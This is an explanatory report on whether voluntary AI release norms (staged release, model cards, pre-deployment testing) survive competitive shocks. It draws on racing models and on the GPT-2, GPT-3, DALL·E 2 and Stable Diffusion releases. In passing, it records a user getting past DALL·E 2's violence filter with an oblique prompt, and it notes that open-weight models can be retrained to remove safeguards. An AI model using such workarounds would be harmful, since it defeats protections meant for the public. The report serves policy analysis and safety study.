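# Whether voluntary AI release norms survive sudden competitive shocks

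## Release norms, competitive shocks and how to tell whether a norm survived

For most of the history of large AI models, the companies that built them decided for themselves when to release a model, who could use it and what to publish about it. By late 2022, several of them were releasing models in stages, publishing documents about the risks and testing models before users got them. They did this for safety, though it made releases slower or more laborious. Each of these practices is a release norm, meaning something that people in the field expect developers to do when they release a model, though no law requires it.

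A competitive shock is a rival's launch, or an event in the market, that suddenly increases the disadvantage of releasing later than others. OpenAI's launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is the familiar example. All three norms take time to follow, so a shock increases the disadvantage of following each of them at the same time.

### The three norms

Staged release means making a model available in steps, with time between them to study the risks. Developers can release progressively larger versions, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, or release a model to one group of users at a time. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the intervals have no standard length, though serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Without a standard, observers can judge whether a stage was too short only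 by comparing it with earlier releases by the same developer or a comparable one.

Documentation began with the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. It states the model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data used to test it, the results (broken down by groups of people where that matters) and the known limits. A system card is a longer document on the risks, tests and safeguards of a deployed AI system, including its filters and interface as well as the model. Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to withhold proprietary details and accepted that describing the training data might be impossible in practice, so a card with little detail is hard to call a breach of the norm.

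In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an outsider checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model behave harmfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws, so a clean result proves less than it seems to. A hurried test and a thorough one can also look the same from outside. The results usually appear in the model card or system card, and a card written before the tests are finished has few results to include, so the third norm depends on the second.

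A norm can exist as a habit, a written commitment or a law, and its form affects how easily a company can abandon it. Solaiman observed that many AI companies published some form of model documentation "without any enforcement mechanisms", and a company can drop such a habit without announcing anything. A voluntary commitment is a public written promise that no court or regulator enforces as such. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made one on September 29, 2026, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. The accord covers internal controls and independent audits, and it keeps American policy self-regulatory, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also write their own commitments, such as safety frameworks, which set out which abilities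 trigger which safeguards before a company trains or releases further, and which the company can amend. Some commitments contain a competitor clause, which makes the safeguards depend on what rivals do. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 legally oblige developers to share some information about risks, so a company that wants to stop has to break the law or get it changed.

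### From fully closed to open weights

What counts as "release" varies widely. Solaiman arranged the options from 2018 to 2022 along a gradient of six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More and more over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's site or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
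| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy the model itself, though some components stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Copy everything, including code and training data | GPT-J |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, since it is a path through the other levels. Gated access, which is limited to approved or waitlisted users, isn't a single level either, because a developer can gate a hosted model or a downloadable one. The developer keeps control only over the hosted model, where it can revoke an account. Approved users of a downloadable model can pass the files on. Solaiman still counts such gates as a useful but unreliable barrier.

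The largest step on the gradient is releasing open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a model has open weights if anyone can download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that this step cannot be undone because copies survive even if hosting sites take the files down, the developer cannot force users to install a fix, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A company that hosts its model can repair it or switch it off if it finds a problem after launch, but testing an open-weight model has to happen before release if it is going to matter.

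The gradient is not a scale from safe to reckless. Openness makes outside audits easier and spreads power beyond a few large firms. A closed model doesn't prove that its maker is cautious, because companies also hold things back to protect trade secrets. Competition can therefore produce behaviour that resembles restraint. Formal availability can also mislead. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates it from who can use a system in practice. A downloadable model that needs a rack of expensive chips may reach fewer people than a free chatbot.

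### Why firms might break a norm they all prefer

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They were writing about the pace of research, but the same difficulty applies to release norms, since a firm may want all companies to be careful but not want to be the only one that is.

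Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity e measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

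Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the enmity is halved, two teams return to complete safety.

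The version in which every team knows every capability is closer to a competitive shock. In it, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e = 1 and the leader believes it is 0.6 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If a rival's surprise launch then reveals that the lead is only 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before.

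That model assumes one race with one winner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, considered the more ordinary case of companies selling products. They described careful development as a collective action problem, in which all firms would do better if all took care, yet each expects to do better by cutting corners. They argued that firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another to do so, if they benefit greatly when all are careful, if a firm that is careful alone loses little, if a firm that cheats alone gains little, and if everyone suffers when nobody is careful. They also argued that drug companies, which gain from speed as well, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. They conceded that their argument applies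 only where being first brings some advantage, which it does not in many markets.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a shock enters the labs' payoffs. Two labs share a market worth 100 and split it equally if they act alike. Testing a model before release costs 5. A lab that skips the test while its rival tests takes a share S of the market. Skipping also carries a penalty P, set here at 40, in liability, lost customers and accidents. Each cell gives one lab's payoff.

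| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| S = 80: lab tests | 45 | 15 |
| S = 80: lab skips | 40 | 10 |
| S = 95: lab tests | 45 | 0 |
| S = 95: lab skips | 55 | 10 |

When S is 80, each lab does better by testing, whatever its rival does, so both test and get 45 each. Suppose a shock raises S to 95, perhaps because customers start committing to whichever product arrives first. A lab that skips testing while its rival tests now gets 55. Both labs skip and get 10 each. They would both prefer to return to 45, but neither can do so alone.

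The norm breaks when S exceeds 45 + P, here 85. The cost of testing hardly matters. If testing were free, the threshold would be 90, and a jump to 95 would still break the norm. The norm breaks because of the market a lab loses while it tests. With S at 95, raising the penalty P above 50 brings testing back. A written promise changes the outcome only if it raises P or lowers S. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the White House accord using a much larger model of research speed. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on pace, so each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

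The example leaves out a lot, and most of what is missing makes the norm sturdier. For instance, firms compete repeatedly. Suppose each lab tests until the other skips testing, then never tests again. With S at 95, a lab that skips gains 10 once and loses 35 in every later round, so it will keep testing if it values next round's income at more than about 22 percent of this round's. That works only if labs can see a breach and can compete for customers again each round. If the first winner locks customers in, later rounds may be worth too little to deter a breach.

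Models disagree about whether it is safer for rivals to see each other's progress. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent with two teams and μ and e at 1. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that concealment does the damage. Their two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, and a firm that hides its progress builds a bigger lead before the other can react. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use the information only to race harder. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms race when the shared danger is low and hold back when it is high, while at levels in between either pattern can sustain itself. In that middle range, a shock might tip firms from restraint into racing just by changing what each expects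 of the other.

The penalty P may shrink if both labs skip testing, because a damaged reputation does less harm when customers have no tested product to turn to. If P falls to 20 in that case and S is back at 80, both labs testing is still stable, but so is both skipping. A lab will then test only if it trusts its rival enough to put the chance that the rival tests above 75 percent. Labs also have to guess P, and one that puts it at 30 instead of 40 will skip even without a shock, when S is 80.

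There is little evidence on whether people in a race reason like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated two-person race. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, contrary to the preregistered prediction and to what the worked example would suggest about P. Exploratory analysis found that players chose unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so. They also chose them more often when they were behind, but this result was significant in only one of the two full versions of the regression (p = 0.048 in one and p = 0.113 in the other). The experiment kept the competition constant, so it cannot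 show what a sudden rise in S would do, and its players were individuals rather than companies.

### Classifying the outcome and finding the cause

After a shock, a norm may survive intact, with the developer doing what it did before at about the same length and depth. It may also survive in reduced form. For example, the system card may come out weeks after the launch or run to a few pages instead of dozens, or testers may get days instead of months. This outcome is the easiest to miss because the company can truthfully say that it published a card and ran tests. But a card published after the public has the model can't inform anyone's decision about whether to release it. A developer may also change the stated rule so that its new conduct complies, or abandon the practice altogether. The three norms should be judged separately, since a company can keep testing its models but stop releasing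 them in stages.

Timing alone does not show that competition caused a company to change its practice, because rivals launch models so often that almost any change follows somebody's release. Better evidence would be a launch date that moved after a rival's announcement, an internal message about the rival, or a different choice by a similar firm that the shock did not affect. Public statements are of limited help because it is convenient for a company to say either that competitors left it no choice or that competition played no part.

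Three other explanations need checking each time. The first is that the developer learned the risk was lower than it had feared. Staged release is meant to produce that knowledge, so a company that widens access after months without serious misuse has followed the norm. The test is whether the finding came before the decision and whether outsiders can examine it.

The technology may also have changed. Withholding the larger versions of a model was sensible when release meant handing over files, but it makes less sense when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can correct it quickly. This explanation and the previous one are hard to separate from competition when the shock is a release of open weights. Once a comparable model is free to download, a developer loses more by waiting and can also argue, perhaps correctly, that its own release adds little danger. The *International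 AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added danger "marginal risk" and points out that a series of small increases can still add up to a large one.

The last alternative is a change in law or politics. A government that stops asking for tests lowers the penalty for skipping them, and a company may then skip them even without pressure from a rival. Conversely, if a statute now requires a safety document, its continued publication is no evidence that the voluntary norm would have held.

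## GPT-2, model cards and early safety testing, 2018–2022

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

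OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that holding it back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. The plan to release the model in steps came later. In May 2019, OpenAI released the second-smallest version and began to call the process staged release. Larger versions followed roughly every three months, the last on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

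The sizes below are in parameters, also called weights. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts of the release still use those figures.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; larger versions for selected partners |
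| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text and a model card |

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, what uses it had seen so far and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It believed many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version. So other developers' abilities affected OpenAI's decisions from the second stage on, when it had no text generator on sale and no customers to lose.

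### What the studies found between stages

OpenAI gave four outside groups the full GPT-2 model to study before releasing it to the public. They worked under a non-commercial agreement that OpenAI also published for others to copy. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether GPT-2's text was still detectable after the model was retrained on a specialised subject.

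Cornell University researchers asked people whether they found news articles credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a real disinformation campaign would work. For the final decision, Cornell scored credibility by model size on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

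OpenAI treated the small rise over the previous version, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. The argument is reasonable, but it compares the full model only with a version that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. The rise over the May version is 0.84 points. Staged release encourages this reasoning because each stage becomes the baseline for the next.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. Detectors were also too inaccurate to rely on. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate to be useful in practice, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95 percent of the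 full model's text.

A hypothetical example shows why 95 percent accuracy is too low. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and the detector got 5 percent of each kind wrong, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

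OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing how the model might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model even though its partners had shown that propagandists could use it and its own detector fell short of the standard OpenAI had set. It gave weight to the lack of observed misuse and to the finding that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. It also noted that the weights would help people build better detectors and that determined people could replicate a model without any release.

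Competition does not seem to have hurried OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model. Other developers had released larger language models since August, including Salesforce's CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters, in September. OpenAI acknowledged these releases but wrote that it had kept to its plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The dates support this. In August, OpenAI expected to release the full model in a few months, and it did so after eleven weeks, about as long as it had waited between the first two stages.

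### How long one lab could hold back

The day after the February announcement, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated the cost of replicating the model. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight chips in a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty chips for a month. Renting ten eight-chip servers from Amazon for that month, at $7.34 an hour each, would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and do it for around $20,000. Howard guessed that a successful replication would take at least a couple of months.

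Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 by early June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes the work, which took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google donated most of the computing power. Leahy announced that he would release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but then changed his mind. He explained in an *Addendum* that his model wrote no better than OpenAI's smallest version, but he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

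By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Within days of OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing time, which Google had donated, at about $50,000, the low end of Howard's range. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of another text generator and got results close to OpenAI's on most datasets. They reasoned that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. They also wrote that they had tried and failed several times to reach OpenAI's researchers.

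OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a public model of this size off the internet for about six months. The delay ended when one capable group published, after several others had chosen not to. This makes the number of capable groups very important. If each group independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 53 percent with six groups and 12 percent with twenty. Real groups influence one another, as Leahy's change of mind suggests, so these figures only illustrate that collective restraint becomes less likely as the number of groups grows.

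Falling costs also increase the number of groups that can train a given model. By 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). OpenAI withheld the training data for much longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the students' substitute dataset became a de facto industry standard because OpenAI had never released its own.

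### The case against withholding, and who followed OpenAI

Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2, and some thought the decision was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, considered GPT-2 good but ordinary work in a post carried by Zeus News. He expected any of dozens of labs to produce something like it within a month or two, and he asked what OpenAI achieved by keeping it private. A comparable model existed by May, so Lipton was nearly right about how fast others would catch up. He was less accurate about how soon one would become public, because most labs that could build such a model chose not to release it.

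Other critics were more concerned about open science. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying the model. Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

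The evidence of danger was also thin. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without providing a detailed analysis or giving academics access to check. That objection was fair in February. The partnerships later answered part of it, but their findings came after OpenAI had decided to withhold the model.

OpenAI's researchers replied that they were not confident good uses would outnumber bad ones, and that this was reason enough for caution. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if people were going to build far more powerful AI, they would need many examples of how to handle risky research, and that someone had to create the first ones. The dispute was partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI thought uncertainty justified a delay, while its critics thought a lab should demonstrate a danger before withholding its work. The magazine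 The Gradient published both positions in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

Howard remained undecided about the delay. He valued the warning period it provided, and compared it to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing its details. But he most feared foreign governments running election campaigns, and they could easily afford the $100,000 cost. That cost would mainly exclude small organisations, which might have built defences.

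Several developers followed OpenAI in withholding their larger models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built GROVER, a generator of fake news articles that was also good at detecting them, and at first released only its smaller versions. The Brown students adapted GROVER's code. Hugging Face, a company that shares language models and tools, published a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 but decided not to release its large model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator, noting that this matched the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. Such matching spreads restraint while others hold back, but it also gives a developer a reason to release more as soon as someone else does.

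Salesforce did not use staged release for CTRL, and Google did not use it for T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters whose weights it released in October 2019. Even people who had adopted staged release had doubts about its first use, with GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

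### Proposals for a neutral board

OpenAI had chosen its own partners. Two years later, a large group of researchers based at Stanford University proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access instead. Their paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021), called for outside audits during a staged release. A board would make it harder for developers to favour friends or shape public perception of their products by picking the testers, and testers would have less reason to soften their findings for fear of losing access.

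Bommasani and colleagues judged that the benefits of releasing models outweighed the harm from people who could misuse a released model but not build one. They thought the most capable wrongdoers, such as state disinformation agencies, could build their own models anyway.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described in more detail how a review board could handle researchers' access to models. A developer would announce which models were available, researchers would submit short proposals, and at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess each proposal. The board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would still make the final decision, but others could see when it departed from the board's advice. Norms would emerge from a series of such cases. Liang and colleagues also thought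 a release should move to a wider group only after some time had passed and the model had met a safety standard. No board of this kind was operating by autumn 2022, so developers continued to choose their own testers and set their own intervals between release stages.

### GPT-3 and access through an API

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, through an API, so customers' software sent requests to OpenAI's computers, where the weights stayed. Customers had to apply for access, and they needed OpenAI's approval before releasing a GPT-3 product to the public. OpenAI said it chose an API because the income would pay for its research, most organisations couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

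*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study of how AI researchers share risky work, draws on 42 interviews and treats GPT-2's staged release and the GPT-3 platform as two trials of new ways to share it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions but opened GPT-3 to increasingly large groups of users, and the term "staged release" became vaguer as a result. According to the online essay *Staged release*, the term has no precise definition for a model behind an API and generally means starting with a narrow group of users. This makes it harder to tell whether a developer has cut the process short.

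The API also suited OpenAI commercially, because the company could bill for every request, while published weights are hard to charge for. Caution and business interest both favored withholding GPT-3's weights, so the decision is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done had the two conflicted.

The GPT-3 waitlist is more informative because it turned customers away. OpenAI kept it for seventeen months and dropped it in November 2021, citing progress on its safeguards. Three months earlier, AI21 Labs had opened Jurassic-1, a language model of similar size, to anyone who signed up. Competition may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but the company's own explanation is also plausible, since it had by then watched people use GPT-3 for well over a year.

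### Model cards, datasheets and the first system card

Documentation was easier to adopt because it didn't require anyone to wait long. Mitchell and colleagues divided their model card into nine parts and filled in two as examples, one for a program that recognises smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores how toxic a comment is.

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a data counterpart to model cards, based on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The makers of a dataset would answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Datasheets complement model cards because a model's faults often come from data that its users never see.

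Companies began to publish model cards in late 2019. That November, Google issued them for two of its image-recognition services and OpenAI published one with the full GPT-2. OpenAI followed the format of Mitchell and colleagues and drew on its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias, which it said were not comprehensive. Adoption elsewhere was patchy. Hugging Face encouraged but did not require people who uploaded models and datasets to add cards, and Bommasani and colleagues found in 2021 that few had been filled out.

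The practice spread further among developers of the largest language models. Google and its sister company DeepMind did not release the weights of their biggest models, PaLM and Gopher, but both included a model card and a datasheet in their papers on the models. Meta also included both documents in its paper on OPT-175B. A card for an unreleased model can inform other researchers, but the model has no users to warn.

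In April 2022, OpenAI published *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, about its system for making images from written descriptions. Only a small group had access to DALL·E 2 at the time, with a waitlist for everyone else. The document, by Pamela Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI, went further than a model card by also covering the filters, the rules for users and the plan for widening access, which makes it a system card despite its title.

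Some of the findings concerned the safeguards. A user could get around a ban on violent images by asking for a horse asleep in a pool of red liquid. Mishkin and colleagues also reported that OpenAI's first attempt to remove sexual images from the training data made DALL·E 2 produce fewer pictures of women in general, so OpenAI adjusted the filter. DALL·E 2 also tended to show builders as men and flight attendants as women. A card about the model alone could have recorded these stereotypes, but not the flaws in the filters. OpenAI published the card before most people could use the system, early enough to affect decisions about wider access.

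### Outside testers and shared recommendations

In February 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team DALL·E 2, and it included their findings in the system card. Outside partners had earlier tested GPT-2, though they mostly measured how the model behaved. OpenAI selected the testers in both cases, so Bommasani and colleagues' objection still applied.

Efforts to turn such habits into common rules began with GPT-2. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI on publication norms in spring 2019, and the two then worked together on the subject. In May 2021 the partnership issued six recommendations. It asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work in papers, research leaders to consider such harms earlier, and conferences to review them. The recommendations covered research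 publication and did not set a waiting period for product launches.

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, advised developers to publish rules against misuse and enforce them, for example by approving applications, filtering content and monitoring use. They also recommended testing models for harmful behaviour, documenting known weaknesses and sharing what they learned about safety. Anthropic, Google's cloud business and others published statements of support.

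The recommendations were the closest that competing sellers had come to a common standard, but the companies made no specific promises to one another. They set no minimum testing period, documentation deadline or penalty, so a company could cut its testing sharply and still claim to follow the advice. The recommendations were also written for developers that control access to their models, whereas groups that released open weights had no applications to approve or accounts to close.

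### How settled each norm was by autumn 2022

Staged release was the least settled of the three. In May 2022 Liang and colleagues found developers taking "divergent positions" and concluded that the field had no norms on release. OpenAI favoured releasing models in stages and providing access through an API. Microsoft gave API access to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. Meta and two collaborative projects, EleutherAI and BigScience, preferred broadly open release, although Meta limited the weights of OPT-175B to approved researchers. EleutherAI's founders included Leahy, who three years earlier had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a model as large as GPT-3, for anyone to download.

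Documentation was the most widely followed norm. By 2022, leading developers normally published model cards for their major language models, whether or not they released the models. The longer system card was still new, and DALL·E 2's was the only prominent example for a generative model.

Some form of testing before release was common. Developers of the largest models routinely published results on bias and toxic language, for instance, but they mostly ran these tests themselves. Testing by outsiders before launch was largely OpenAI's practice, and nobody had settled how long it should take or what result should stop a release.

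Before the summer of 2022, no developer had clearly lost a market because it followed one of these norms. GPT-2 was not a product. GPT-3 had a waitlist, but for its first fourteen months no rival sold a model of similar size to the general public. Google and Anthropic had unreleased chatbots, and neither had yet lost users to a competitor's. In the previous section's payoff example, a lab skips testing only if doing so wins a large enough share of the market, and before that summer there was hardly a market to win. This first changed in image generation.

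## Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and gated access, 2022–2023

By spring 2022, both OpenAI and Google had models that could turn a written description into a convincing picture. OpenAI admitted people to DALL·E 2 from a waitlist, while Google described its model, Imagen, but didn't let the public use it. In August, the start-up Stability AI released the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. This was the first competitive shock to gated access, and it came three months before ChatGPT.

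### Image models in 2022

| Date in 2022 | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI | Previewed DALL·E 2 to chosen users, with a waitlist for others |
| May 18 | OpenAI | Began admitting up to 1,000 people a week |
| Mid-July | Midjourney | Opened its image generator to the public |
| July 20 | OpenAI | Began a paid beta and invited a million people from the waitlist |
| Early August | Stability AI | Let testers use Stable Diffusion on its own computers |
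| Second week of August | Stability AI | Gave the weights to approved researchers |
| August 17 (reported) | None | Someone leaked the weights |
| August 22 | Stability AI | Released the weights to everyone |
| September 19 | OpenAI | Let users upload and edit photos of faces |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Ended the waitlist |

OpenAI first gave access to DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). It presented the system as research and not as a product, Fortune (2022) reported. Six weeks later, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05 percent of the images they downloaded or shared were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those. Even if users had shared all 3 million,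 that would mean at most 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations. The count leaves out any violations that nobody flagged, and OpenAI had picked these early users. Jang wrote that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that OpenAI began letting users share realistic faces generated by DALL·E 2 in June 2022. In the July beta, users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI still rejected uploads of photos with realistic faces, which its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists as a safeguard against deceptive images.

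Stability AI went through similar stages in about three weeks. It first ran a hosted test and admitted people in waves, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. At that rate, they made as many images in less than two days as DALL·E 2's users had made in six weeks. The company then gave the weights to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and promised a public release soon.

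Someone leaked the weights before that release, twelve days after the hosted launch according to Solaiman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to August 17 and records that users of the forum 4chan reportedly made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Stability AI had already planned to publish the weights, so the leak probably shortened the staged release by only a few days. Even without it, the intervals between stages would have been too short for serious research on social effects.

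With the public version, users no longer needed anyone's permission. It was free to use commercially and could run on a home computer with a powerful enough graphics card, as Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* a week after the release.

### Did Stable Diffusion end the DALL·E 2 waitlist?

OpenAI ended its DALL·E 2 waitlist 37 days after the public release of Stable Diffusion. It said that its experience with users "has allowed us to improve our safety systems, making wider availability possible today". OpenAI cited stronger filters against sexual and violent images and new ways to detect misuse, and did not mention competitors. VentureBeat reported the decision in the context of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. *What You May Have Missed #3*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, said that most readers probably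 already had access to DALL·E 2 or were using one of those rivals.

The dates partly support OpenAI's explanation. It sped up admissions most in July, a month before Stable Diffusion's release. At May's rate of 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have needed about 19 years to admit a million, but in July it planned to invite that many within weeks. When it ended the waitlist ten weeks later, it had more than 1.5 million active users.

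But competition had begun before July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won* reports that DALL·E Mini, an open imitation that made much worse pictures, was drawing 200,000 users a day while most people waited for DALL·E 2. Midjourney had also opened to the public just before OpenAI's paid beta. So the July decision doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without rivals.

OpenAI's decision to drop its rule on photos of faces is harder to explain by safety alone. It listed the rule as a safeguard in July and dropped it two months later, four weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that its filters had become more robust and that users had asked for the change, including a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL·E to help patients visualise results. Verdict connected the change to growing competition from services with fewer restrictions. Better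 filters could have justified the change, but outsiders could not check whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI did not publish how much the filters had improved, and its September announcement on the waitlist gave the number of users and images but did not update the misuse figures from May.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to end the waitlist. It had been charging for images since July, so new users could bring in money, and it may have used the waitlist partly to ration computing power.

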